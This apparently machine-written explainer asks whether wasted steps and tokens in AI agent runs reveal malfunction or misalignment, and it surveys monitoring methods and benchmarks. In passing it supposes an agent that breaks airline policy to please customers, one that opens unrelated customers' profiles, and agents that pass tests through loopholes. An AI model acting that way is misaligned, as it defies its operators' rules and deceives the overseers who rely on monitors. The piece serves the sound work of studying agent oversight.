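# Redundant steps and resource use in AI agent runs as signs of malfunction or misalignment

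## What does an agent run consist of, and why might waste in it matter?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over several steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. Companies use agents to write code, research questions on the web and answer customers. Many runs include steps that turn out to be unnecessary, such as fetching the same record twice, opening a file and never using it, or retrying an action many times. This waste costs money, and it might also help reveal problems with the agent. People who oversee thousands of runs can't read them all, but they can easily count steps and tokens. These counts would help them find problems if unusually repetitive or expensive runs were a sign that something had gone wrong. However, an agent can either fail at its task or competently pursue the wrong goal, and evidence that waste is a sign of the first problem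 doesn't show that it is also a sign of the second.

### One run, step by step

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of customer-service agents in which a second language model plays the customer and the agent works on a mock airline database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent must follow a written policy. When a customer wants to cancel a flight, the agent must obtain the customer's user ID, the reservation ID and the reason for cancelling. It may cancel only if the customer has not flown any part of the trip and at least one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason.

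A language model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, carries out actions such as opening a database. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent as a loop that takes the user's input and has the model generate either a tool call or a reply. A tool call is short, structured text that names a function and its arguments. The harness runs the function and returns the result to the model. The tool list for the airline test in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) includes `get_reservation_details`, `cancel_reservation` and `transfer_to_human_agents`.

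In a tidy run, the harness might send the model the policy, the tool descriptions and the customer's opening message, and the model asks for the two IDs and the reason. That is one step, or one turn of the loop. When the customer answers, the model calls `get_reservation_details`, and the result shows a business-class ticket for a flight that has not yet left. In the third step, the model lists its planned actions and asks for a clear yes, which the policy requires before any change to the database. In the fourth, it calls `cancel_reservation`. In the fifth, it tells the customer that the refund will arrive within five to seven business days, and the run ends.

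The full record of such a run is its trajectory. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Redundant or Necessary?*, write it as the customer's request *q* followed by one triple for each step:

τ = {*q*, (*r*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀), …, (*r*_T, *a*_T, *o*_T)}

Here *r* is the model's reasoning, *a* is its action (a tool call, or none if it only sends a message) and *o* is the observation that comes back. Hu and colleagues' opening example is a less efficient attempt at the same task. The agent fetches the reservation, fetches it again some steps later and gets an identical answer, then gives up and tries to transfer the customer to a human, but the tool returns a network error. They mark both the second look-up and the failed transfer as redundant, meaning roughly that deleting them from a successful run would not make it fail. The agent caused the repeated look-up, but the transfer failed because of the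 network, so the two steps indicate different problems.

The usual scores do not measure this waste. τ²-bench grades a run on its outcome, for example on whether the database ended in the right state, so an agent that gets there in fifteen steps earns the same score as one that needs five, even though the extra steps add to the bill.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

Models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers charge by the token. A model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the harness has to resend the policy, the tool descriptions, and all earlier messages and tool results. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent that carried the whole conversation unchanged into each new round, and found that input accounted for more of the bill than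 output.

Suppose a run starts with 10,000 tokens of context and each step adds 2,000. The first step reads 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000, the third 14,000. With *C* for the starting context, *d* for the addition per step and *n* for the number of steps, the total input is

*nC* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The agent reads 580,000 tokens in a twenty-step run and 1,960,000 in a forty-step run, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the reading by about 3.4. Input grows quadratically when each step adds a fixed number of tokens, because the second term of the formula rises with the square of *n*. Bai and colleagues overstate this growth by calling it exponential.

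The same calculation shows how much reading a single useless step adds. A twenty-first step that adds 2,000 tokens raises the total from 580,000 to 630,000, an increase of 50,000 tokens, or twenty-five times the step's own length. The increase is the same whether the useless step comes early or late. An early step has little history to read, but every later step then has to read its text, while a late step has to read a long history itself.

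Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt, and if the next call begins with exactly the same text, it charges much less for that text. *Prompt caching*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists the standard rate as a tenth of the normal input price. The table applies that rate to the example and leaves out any surcharge for storing text in the cache.

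| Steps | Input tokens read | Of these, read before | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | 162,000 | 44,200 |
| 20 | 580,000 | 532,000 | 101,200 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | 1,872,000 | 275,200 |
| 80 | 7,120,000 | 6,952,000 | 863,200 |

Caching cuts the cost of the twenty-step run by more than four-fifths, though cost still grows faster than the number of steps. Savings in practice vary by provider. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran research agents with a 10,000-token system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the best setting for each model, caching cut the cost of a session by 41 to 80 percent.

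In real runs, the history also grows less evenly than in the example. Reading a large file can add far more than 2,000 tokens at once, and some harnesses shorten the history as it grows.

A bill can also rise when the agent has done nothing unusual, because the discount depends on an exact match from the first token onwards. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in PrivateGPT, an open-source program for asking questions about private documents. Its developers had put the current time, down to fractions of a second, at the front of the system prompt. No two calls began with the same text, so the provider reprocessed the whole prompt every time. The answers stayed correct and no error appeared. Someone who checked only the bill would have seen an expensive agent, even though its trajectory contained no wasted steps.

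### Malfunction and misalignment

An agent malfunctions when it fails at its task because of error, confusion or a faulty environment. It is misaligned when it competently pursues something other than what the user or developer intended. The cancellation desk can illustrate both, because its software does not check whether a cancellation is allowed. Barres and colleagues warn the agent in their policy that it must check this itself before making the call.

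Suppose a customer whose plans have changed wants to cancel an uninsured basic economy ticket booked a week ago, which the airline's policy forbids. One agent misreads the ticket as business class and cancels it. This is a malfunction, because the agent was trying to apply the policy and made a mistake. Another agent understands both the ticket and the rule but cancels anyway, because its training rewarded satisfying customers. This is misalignment, because the agent was pursuing something the airline did not want.

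These two hypothetical runs could have identical tool calls and arguments, the same number of steps, and the same cost. The only recorded difference might be in the reasoning, if the model writes it out and the harness keeps it. Neither run contains any waste, so a run can malfunction or be misaligned without being wasteful. The open question is whether a wasteful run is more likely to be malfunctioning or misaligned.

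Whether waste comes from malfunction or misalignment affects what an overseer does next. A better tool description or a repaired environment may fix a malfunction. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found three coding harnesses that started their tasks in the wrong Python environment, so imports failed and the agents retried repeatedly. The remedy there is to fix the harness. Such repairs would not help with the agent that cancels forbidden tickets to please customers, and clearer tools might only make it faster.

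### Three readings of a wasteful run

When a run looks wasteful, with many repeats or a bill well above the norm, there are three broad explanations.

**The agent is stuck.** It has lost track of what it already knows, or keeps hitting an error it cannot interpret, and it repeats steps without making progress. The duplicate look-up in Hu and colleagues' illustration could be a mild case. On this reading, waste is a symptom of malfunction, and stopping the run early saves money at little risk.

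**The agent is pursuing something else.** Suppose the cancellation agent finds the right reservation and then opens the profiles of a dozen other customers. Each call works, but none helps cancel the flight. Pursuing a second goal takes extra steps, which is the main reason to expect misalignment to show up in resource use. But an agent can also misbehave without extra steps. The one in the previous section that cancelled a forbidden ticket needed none, and refusing might have taken it longer.

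**The task or the environment demanded the effort.** Barres and colleagues give an ordinary example in a run from their telecom test, where a customer has lost service on one phone number. The customer's record lists three lines by internal code, without phone numbers, so the agent opens the first, finds that it belongs to a different number, and opens the second, which is the right one. The agent could not have known that the first look-up would be unnecessary, and a careful human clerk would have done the same.

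Users can also make an agent do extra work. In an example from *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), a customer insists on cancelling a basic economy ticket that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent explains the rule, the customer appeals to good service and then to loyalty, and the agent explains the rule again in nearly the same words. A monitor that looks for repetition would flag this conversation, although the agent is following the airline's policy.

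It can be hard to tell whether an agent is stuck or its environment is demanding. When Zeng and colleagues cut off network access during coding tasks, agents often kept retrying installations and looking for other routes to resources they could not reach. Each attempt was reasonable on its own, and the language model used to judge waste did not count many of them as wasteful. The runs produced substantially more output, but a smaller share of it was classed as waste. An agent can therefore take sensible steps while the run as a whole makes no progress. Total consumption and waste need separate measurements because a run can use a lot of resources even when little of it could be safely deleted.

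### How to score a monitor

A monitor raises an alarm based on such observations, for instance by flagging every run that uses more than a set number of tokens. Four measures describe how well a monitor works. In these measures, a "bad" run is one the monitor is meant to catch.

- The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that it flags.
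- Precision is the share of flagged runs that really are bad.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so that 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

Precision depends on how common bad runs are. If a monitor detects 80 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy ones, then in 1,000 runs of which 200 are bad, it flags 160 bad runs and 40 healthy ones, for a precision of 80 percent. If only 20 of the 1,000 are bad, the same monitor flags 16 bad runs and 49 healthy ones, and precision drops to about 25 percent. A monitor that is useful against a common malfunction could therefore produce mostly false alarms when the target is a rare kind of misalignment, even if it separated bad runs from healthy ones equally well in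 both cases. Its AUROC would not show this difference, because AUROC does not depend on how many of the runs are bad.

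## How are redundant steps and wasted tokens measured?

The easiest measures for a monitor to collect are totals for the whole run, such as steps, tokens, money and time. Measuring how much of this was unnecessary takes more work. Researchers have compared runs with the path a human took, written rules that catch repeated calls, and had people or language models review the record piece by piece. The finer methods take more effort to apply, and they differ in what they count as waste.

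### Totals

Token counts and step counts can rank two agents in opposite orders. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the same 50 tasks at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before it acts. At low effort, the agent generated 1,598 tokens and took 56.0 steps per task. At medium effort, it generated 4,125 tokens and took 32.5 steps. An overseer who counted only tokens would therefore have judged the medium-effort agent more wasteful, even though it took fewer steps.

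In this case, the number of steps was the better indicator. The low-effort agent took longer, at 492 seconds per task compared with 268, and scored lower, at 33.6 percent compared with 57.6. Aggarwal and colleagues found that it took extra steps because it kept repeating actions that did not work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations.

Measuring resource use in money makes the result depend on each model's prices. In the same tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matched the top score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in almost the same time, but cost $0.11 per task compared with Astra's $0.71. A spending limit that suited one would be useless for the other. Time depends on the system around the agent. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to at most 28 milliseconds, a screenshot could arrive before the application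 had reacted. Astra once opened a "Save As" dialog, received a screenshot without it, and didn't get one that showed it until 5.8 seconds later.

The number of actions in a step can vary between agent set-ups. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on single elements of web pages, such as date pickers and sliders, with a limit of 20 steps. In three of its four set-ups, each step was one action, but in the fourth a step could include up to four, so an agent could take up to 80 actions in 20 logged steps.

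Tasks also differ in how much work they require. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a desktop test from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the lab's earlier version. A 300-call run that is ordinary in the new test would therefore be alarming in the old one. A low total can also mean that the agent got less done. GPT-5.5 used under a fifth of the tokens of the best agent in *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8, but levelled off at about 13 percent of tasks completed, while Opus reached 20.6 percent.

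### Comparing a run with a reference path

One way to account for differences between tasks is to divide the agent's steps by the number the task requires, which someone must first work out. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, did this for all 369 tasks in the original OSWorld, which use ordinary programs such as a spreadsheet, a mail client and a web browser. Most tasks came with a source, such as a forum answer that listed the steps. Two graduate students translated these steps into mouse and keyboard actions, worked out the remaining tasks themselves, checked each other's results, and carried out every path to confirm that it passed.

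Each path has two step counts. The single-action count treats every click or keystroke command as a step. The grouped count combines all the actions someone could take from the same screenshot, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter, into one step. Spreadsheet tasks averaged 13.2 steps on the first count and 4.5 on the second, so the choice of unit alone changes the ratio almost threefold.

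From these paths Abhyankar and colleagues built a Weighted Efficiency Score, or WES. With *h* for the human steps on a task, *a* for the agent's steps, *r* equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *n* tasks in all:

WES⁺ = (1/*n*) Σ *r* · *h*/*a*

WES = WES⁺ · (1 − *f*/*S*)

Here *f* is the average number of steps in failed runs and *S* is the step limit. An agent that succeeds in twice the human number of steps gets half a point for the task. The second line lowers the whole score if the agent uses up its step limit before failing.

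The best of the 16 agents they scored succeeded on 41.4 percent of tasks, but its WES was only 15.6 percent on the single-action count and 9.6 percent on the grouped one. They concluded that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Those factors are 41.4 divided by 15.6 and by 9.6, but they don't isolate extra steps, because WES also penalizes slow failures. If an agent matched the human path in every success but used half its limit on the average failure, its WES would be half its success rate. The same division would give a factor of two, even though none of its successful runs contained an extra step.

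*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web-browsing agents, separates the two by averaging *a*/*h* over successful runs only. OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference, while other agents came out at about 1.0. Those other agents tended to commit to one route early and get stuck at dead ends. Because the average excludes the stuck runs, an agent can score 1.0 by succeeding only on tasks where its first guess is right.

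A reference path is easiest to obtain for short tasks. Guan and colleagues had a person do each of their 2,910 tasks twice, removed mistakes from the recordings and kept the shorter one. The median path had two steps. For long tasks on the open web, the shortest route may be unknown, so *Odysseys* (2026), a test built from such tasks, uses no reference and divides the agent's score by its number of steps. The result can be compared only between agents on the same tasks, because a perfect score in 100 steps gives a tenth of the result of a perfect score in ten steps, even if the longer task had no shorter route.

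The human paths also come from people who already knew which steps to take. A forum answer lists the clicks that work and leaves out the menus its writer opened first. An agent that has to look for a setting will therefore seem inefficient even if it searches sensibly. A ratio of 2.6 also doesn't show which steps were extra.

### Rules for repeated calls

Simple rules can point to particular steps at almost no cost. DeepEval's *Agent Loop Detection* documents one such check in an open-source library for testing language-model applications. It turns each tool call into a fingerprint made of the tool's name and its arguments, and counts how often each fingerprint appears. Three identical calls count as a mild loop and six as a severe one. Two further checks look for consecutive outputs with nearly the same wording and for functions that call themselves. Each check gives 1 for no problem, 0.5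 for a mild one or 0 for a severe one, and the overall score is

0.40 · repeated calls + 0.35 · repeated wording + 0.25 · self-calls

By default, a run passes if it scores 0.5 or higher. Under this formula, an agent that made the same call a hundred times but showed neither of the other symptoms would score 0.60 and pass, although the documentation gives a score of 0.4 in an example like this.

DeepEval does not compare the results of the calls. An agent that checks every minute whether a long computation has finished makes identical calls for a good reason, and the last one returns something new. The stuck detector in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, compares results as well as actions. It raises an alarm when the same action has produced the same observation four times or an error three times, or when two actions and their results have alternated for six cycles. It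 only checks what has happened since the user's last message, so a user who asks for a second look does not set it off. No single rule fits every tool, so OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, lets them define what makes two calls "the same" and exempt any tool they know repeats harmlessly.

Exact matching also misses repetition with small variations. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent asked to make Bing the default search engine. Its planning model correctly gave the instruction to click in the settings list, but a second model, which converted instructions into screen coordinates, kept producing points near the browser's tabs. The agent reached its limit of 100 steps, 72 of them in loops. Because the coordinates can shift slightly between clicks, a fingerprint of the arguments would treat many of these clicks as different. To detect such loops, Abhyankar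 and colleagues required two neighbouring steps to match on at least two of four signs: similar text from the planner, similar action text, coordinates within 50 pixels, and nearly identical screenshots.

All these rules detect repetition, so they miss it when an agent opens the wrong file once or retrieves a record and never uses it.

### Removing one step at a time

Hu and colleagues start from the outcome. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run τ completes its task and 0 if it does not, and let τ₋ₜ be the same run without step *t*. Their indicator for a redundant step is

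Δₜ(τ) = 1 if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ₋ₜ) = 1, and 0 otherwise

The redundant steps of the run are then the set of all *t* for which Δₜ(τ) = 1.

This definition covers wrong files and unused records as well as repeats, but it doesn't say what happens after the step is deleted. Hu and colleagues specify that the other steps stay unchanged. This works only if the later steps must still have the information they relied on. Without that requirement, deleting a look-up would just mean replaying the recorded calls without it. A look-up changes nothing in the airline's database, so the recorded cancellation would still go through, and every look-up in every successful run would be redundant. Hu and colleagues cannot have intended this, because their instructions to annotators give a look-up of the customer's details as an example of a necessary step.

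Even on that reading, the definition overcounts repeated steps. If an agent fetches the same reservation twice before cancelling it, either look-up could be removed and the other would still supply the details, so the definition marks both as redundant. Only one is superfluous, because without either the agent would cancel a ticket it had never checked. Deleting steps one at a time and testing the shortened run after each deletion would avoid this, but the order of deletion would then determine which look-up is kept. In practice, Hu and colleagues follow a convention of labelling a call as a duplicate only if it repeats an earlier one.

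The definition is not useful for failed runs, because there is no success for a deletion to preserve. *Z*(τ) is 0, so Δₜ is 0 for every step, and an agent that tried the same broken command a hundred times before giving up would have no redundant steps. This seriously limits the definition's use for detecting malfunction, since failed runs are the ones an overseer most wants to find.

### Labels from people and from models

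Hu and colleagues built a labelled dataset, RedundancyBench, to test whether anyone can apply such a definition. They ran the model Qwen-3.6-Plus on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks and kept the 200 successful runs out of 278, with more than 8,000 steps in all. Because τ²-bench's fixed set of tools limits what can go wrong, they also inserted artificial redundant steps. They do not report how many steps they inserted, so the dataset can be used to test detectors but not to measure how much redundancy agents produce on their own.

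The labels cover four types of step. An abnormal step is a tool call that fails by accident, for instance from a network error. A duplicated step repeats an earlier call with the same tool, arguments and output. An incorrect step calls a tool that is unrelated to the task or that cannot run yet, such as a request for a customer's profile before the customer has given an ID. An exploratory step is part of a search but does not contribute to the result, as when an agent opens flight FA-1002 before cancelling FA-1003.

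Annotation took three rounds. Software first marked candidates by rule: calls that repeated an earlier call and its result, calls missing from τ²-bench's own list of correct actions, and messages with phrases such as "Service unavailable". Six experts in AI agents then corrected the marks, explained each correction and stated how confident they were. In the last round, each expert reviewed some of another's work, and the experts revised the instructions where they disagreed badly. Annotating a single run took about an hour, and the whole collection took roughly 200 hours.

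The labels do not always follow the definition. If a step contains both a necessary call and a redundant one, annotators mark the whole step as redundant, although deleting it could make the run fail. They also mark a step as redundant when they are unsure. Hu and colleagues do not report how often two experts agreed before discussing a case, so it is hard to know how high a good detector could score.

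They then asked three language models to find the redundant steps, showing them either one step alone, a step with three neighbours on each side, or the whole run. The score for each run is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the detection rate). F1 is high only if the model finds most of the redundant steps and raises few false alarms. The table gives the published averages, in percent.

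| What the model sees | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 4.25 | 8.20 | 11.50 |
| The step and six neighbours | 15.08 | 24.88 | 20.49 |
| The whole run | 16.69 | 22.88 | 13.42 |

The best published score is 24.88, but there seems to be an error in the GPT-5.4 column. When given the whole run, GPT-5.4 scored 21.03 on airline tasks, 8.03 on retail and 57.31 on telecom. The mean of these is 28.8, but the paper lists it as 16.69. The corrected figure would be the best score, and it would weaken Hu and colleagues' conclusion from the averages that too much context makes detection worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4o did lose accuracy when given the whole run, but GPT-5.4 improved in all three domains.

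Models did better when they only had to decide whether a run contained any redundant step. GPT-5.4 was right 70.88 percent of the time with the six neighbouring steps but 43.17 percent with single steps, which is worse than a coin toss. On the retail runs, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o both scored 43.18 percent with the six neighbours, as they would if both had called every run redundant. Giving the judge τ²-bench's list of correct actions also helped. With the whole run in view, the list raised GPT-4o's step-level score on airline runs from 12.54 to 24.37, which is still low for a judge with that information.

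The low scores may be partly due to how recall is calculated. If a run contains no redundant steps, recall is zero divided by zero, and the published formula does not cover this case. If these runs are scored as zero, even a perfect detector would score well below 100.

### Marking wasted text

Zeng and colleagues look for waste within steps as well as between them. They define waste as any text or tool call that the agent could have left out without losing useful work, and they sort it into four patterns. *Restate* means repeating what is already in the context, such as a paragraph of the policy or the agent's own plan. *Duplicate-fetch* means retrieving the same unchanged information again. *Padding* is text that does not advance the task, such as a long expression of sympathy. A *detour* is exploration that was reasonable when the agent tried it but proved unnecessary. The first three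 make up strict waste, which the agent could have avoided at the time. Strict waste excludes detours because an agent often has to try an approach to learn that it doesn't work.

A language model judge reads the complete trajectory, quotes verbatim every stretch that could be removed, assigns each to a pattern, and states which later step depends on what remains. Software then finds the quotations, deletes them and recounts the tokens. A quotation that does not appear in the trajectory counts as a fabrication. The instructions resolve the problem of the two look-ups by keeping the first and counting repeats as waste. They exempt a second look that confirms a change. Because the judge is not told whether the run succeeded, the method also works on failed runs, which the removal definition cannot handle.

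Zeng and colleagues checked the judge's marks by testing whether deleting the marked text did any harm, not by comparing the marks with human labels. They used Kimi-K3, a model that shows its reasoning in full. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and MCP-Atlas, a set of open-ended requests that require many unfamiliar tools.

In the first test they stopped a run partway, deleted the strict waste up to that point and let the agent continue.

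| Tasks | Where they stopped the run | Share of the agent's text deleted | Solved originally | Solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% through | 19.8% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50% through | 14.2% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% through | 15.9% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 1 | 47.5% | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 2 | 40.8% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
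| MCP-Atlas | After turn 3 | 32.0% | 71.8% | 73.2% |

The exception is MCP-Atlas after the first turn, where success fell by almost ten points. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way. If the deletion had no effect and tasks were equally likely to flip either way, all nine flips would be losses about once in 500 tries. The judge's instructions may be responsible, because they class any repetition of the user's request as waste, even when the agent opens with it. An agent facing a vague request and a long list of tools may need to restate the request in its own words before it can plan.

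The second test asked whether deletion changed what the agent did next. At each sampled turn they generated 16 continuations from the original record and 16 from the record without the marked reasoning. They measured the difference between two actions as the share of words that the two did not have in common, and then compared the two groups with a quantity called energy distance:

energy distance = 2 · (mean difference between groups) − (mean difference within group 1) − (mean difference within group 2)

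If the deletion has no effect, actions from different groups differ no more than actions from the same group, and the result is close to zero. On SWE-bench Verified, 3.0 percent of turns showed a significant shift, compared with 25.0 percent when the researchers deleted all earlier reasoning. At their threshold of *p* < 0.05, chance alone would produce about 5 percent, so most of the shifts in the 3.0 percent could be noise. On MCP-Atlas, the shares were 10.5 and 37.9 percent, and 10.5 percent is too high to be explained by chance.

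In the third test, the judge worked during the run, without knowledge of later steps. At each turn it cut restated text and padding from the agent's reasoning, and the agent then produced its action again from the shortened version. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 41 percent of the reasoning, and the success rate moved from 89.0 to 89.5 percent. On MCP-Atlas, it removed 46 percent, and the success rate fell from 65.0 to 62.3 percent. Deleting all the reasoning on MCP-Atlas lowered the success rate by nine points, so cutting only the text the judge considered unnecessary caused nearly a third of that loss. The judge's marks are therefore fairly safe to act on for software repair and less so for open-ended tasks.

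Zeng and colleagues estimated that roughly 18 percent of output tokens were wasted across all the runs they collected from six models. For more than 45 percent of tasks, one agent wasted more output tokens than another agent used in total to solve the task. The 18 percent includes detours, which made up most of the waste for almost every model. The first and third tests left detours out, so the best evidence for the judge covers only the smaller part of what it marks as waste. The 18 percent also counts only output tokens, so it excludes the tokens used to reread the wasted text at later steps.

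### Why detection looks hard in one study and workable in the other

Hu and colleagues conclude that models are poor at finding redundant steps, while Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model can find waste reliably enough to act on. The two results are compatible, mainly because the tests measure different things. Deletion tests measure whether the marked material was safe to remove, not how much waste the judge missed, whereas RedundancyBench penalizes every missed redundant step. A judge that marked one empty phrase in each run would pass every deletion test, because removing the phrase changes nothing, but would score close to zero on RedundancyBench. The actual judge marked more than 40 percent of the reasoning in the third test, but it is unknown how much more a careful person would have found.

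Another difference is that RedundancyBench labels only tool calls, while much of what Zeng and colleagues delete is repeated wording. A model can recognise repeated wording by comparing two passages. To decide whether a look-up was necessary, a judge has to work out which later decisions depended on it, sometimes dozens of steps later.

Exploration seems to be the hardest part to measure. *AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had a model and human annotators score 30 web-browsing runs on five qualities. The correlation between the two sets of scores (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.78 for how well the agent divided up its task, but 0.39 for how well it backtracked and explored, the lowest of the five. The sample is small, and the annotators were rating skill, not redundancy. Still, both judgements depend on whether an attempt that led nowhere was worth making. Hu and colleagues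 count exploratory steps among the redundant ones a detector must find, whereas the deletion tests for strict waste don't require this judgement.

The judges were also set up differently. Hu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o with reasoning switched off and told them to mark suspicious calls as redundant. Zeng and colleagues required their judge to quote its evidence and, for anything it kept, to name the later work that relied on it. Running that judge on the RedundancyBench labels would show how much of the gap comes from the instructions, but neither team reports doing so.

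### One run under every measure

An invented run shows how much the measures can differ. A customer wants to cancel a business-class trip and has two reservations. The agent succeeds in ten steps and writes 900 tokens. The last three columns show the results of applying the removal definition, the annotators' instructions and the token-waste judge's instructions.

| Step | What the agent does | Output tokens | Removable alone? | Annotators' label | Wasted tokens |
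|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the customer's ID and reason | 60 | not counted | not counted | 0 |
| 2 | Opens the customer's profile, which lists reservations A and B | 60 | no | necessary | 0 |
| 3 | Opens A, the wrong trip | 60 | yes | exploratory | 60 (detour) |
| 4 | Opens B, the right trip | 60 | yes | necessary | 0 |
| 5 | Opens B again, with the same result | 60 | yes | duplicated | 60 (duplicate-fetch) |
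| 6 | Quotes the policy at length and asks for a yes | 300 | not counted | not counted | 200 (restate) |
| 7 | Cancels B, but gets a network error | 60 | yes | abnormal | 0 |
| 8 | Cancels B successfully | 60 | no | necessary | 0 |
| 9 | Opens B to confirm that the cancellation worked | 60 | yes | doubtful | 0 |
| 10 | Explains the refund and adds a long farewell | 120 | not counted | not counted | 40 (padding) |

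Ten steps and 900 tokens mean little without other runs for comparison. The shortest route has six steps (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10), so the ratio of steps taken to steps needed is 1.67. A human clerk who could not tell the reservations apart would also have opened A, and compared with that seven-step path, the ratio is 1.43.

DeepEval's rule finds three identical calls, at steps 4, 5 and 9, and reports a mild loop, but the run still passes with a score of 0.80. OpenHands's detector reports nothing because no call returns the same result four times. The removal definition marks five of the seven tool calls, including both early look-ups of B. The annotators' instructions give three clear cases and one doubtful one. The token-waste judge marks 360 of the 900 tokens (40 percent) as wasted, and 240 of those are in two messages that the tool-call labels don't cover.

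The sharpest disagreements are over steps 7 and 9. The annotators' label for step 7 counts a network fault against the agent, whereas the other judge has little reason to flag a sensible attempt. Step 9 is what a careful employee would do after an error, and under the token-waste instructions it isn't waste. Under the removal definition it is redundant, as is every check that finds nothing wrong, because deleting such a check never changes a successful outcome.

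## Do failed runs use more resources than successful ones?

Failed runs use more resources on average. In three studies of coding agents, they used between about 1.25 and 5 times as many resources as successful runs. However, most of these comparisons are between hard tasks and easy ones, and the link is much weaker when the same agent repeats the same task. The evidence is also only about malfunction, because the researchers scored runs by testing the finished work, and an agent that passed the tests through a loophole would count as a success.

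### Comparisons across runs

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran four coding agents once on each of 404 bugs. Each bug required edits in at least two separate places in a program. The costs in the table are estimates based on token counts and November 2025 prices.

| Agent | Bugs repaired | Cost of a successful run | Cost of a failed run | Cost ratio | Time, successful | Time, failed |
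|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 27.0% | $0.49 | $0.62 | 1.26 | 335 s | 451 s |
| Gemini CLI | 43.1% | $0.37 | $2.02 | 5.42 | 152 s | 472 s |
| Codex | 87.4% | $0.17 | $0.30 | 1.74 | 310 s | 1,332 s |
| Claude Code | 92.8% | $1.88 | $3.69 | 1.96 | 346 s | 642 s |

Gemini CLI failed on 57 percent of the bugs, and those runs accounted for 88 percent of its spending. The share of its commands that edited files rose from 26 percent in successful runs to 43 percent in failed ones, while the share that ran tests fell from 23 to 18 percent. Claude Code's failed runs had fewer edits than its successful ones and more searches through file contents. A monitor that flagged excessive editing would therefore suit Gemini CLI but miss Claude Code's failures.

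*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each task twice per release. Failed runs averaged 697,700 tokens and 12.95 tool calls, compared with 258,700 tokens and 7.2 tool calls for successful runs.

The third comparison comes from *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven harnesses and five models on a single task in a GitHub repository. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a directory. The researchers inspected the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report. The paper reports a median of 181,806 input tokens for failed runs and 81,510 for completed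 ones, though it later gives these figures as 170,937 and 83,600.

Neither figure for failed runs matches the breakdown of those runs. Only six runs failed. Three worked through the command line and used 234,675 tokens in total. Two of these are listed individually at 66,448 and 94,572 tokens, which leaves 73,655 for the third. The other three failed runs had a catalogue of GitHub tools attached and used 542,232 tokens in total, so the smallest used at most 180,744. The median of six numbers is the midpoint of the third and fourth, so the median for failed runs cannot exceed about 138,000 tokens. By the median, failed runs therefore used at most about 1.7 times as many tokens as completed ones, not twice as many.

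Even that gap is partly due to which harnesses the failures occurred on. All six occurred on the five harnesses that used the most tokens. The other two, pi and Tau, completed all eight of their runs with medians of about 15,000 and 16,000 tokens, which lowers the overall median for completed runs and widens the gap. Within a single harness, failed runs can use fewer tokens than completed ones. A model with 27 billion parameters failed on opencode after 66,448 tokens, about half the median for completed runs on that harness. On Claude Code, the same model found the issue but abandoned the task after 94,572 tokens, compared with a median of 260,170 for completed runs. These comparisons are rough because the medians mix several models.

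### Why a gap in averages does not identify a fault

Hard tasks take more work, and agents fail at them more often. That alone can make failed runs use far more resources on average than successful ones. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs on easy tasks and 20 of 100 runs on hard tasks. Each easy run uses 100,000 tokens and each hard run uses 500,000, whether or not it succeeds.

| | Easy runs | Hard runs | Average tokens |
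|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 90 | 20 | 173,000 |
| Failed | 10 | 80 | 456,000 |

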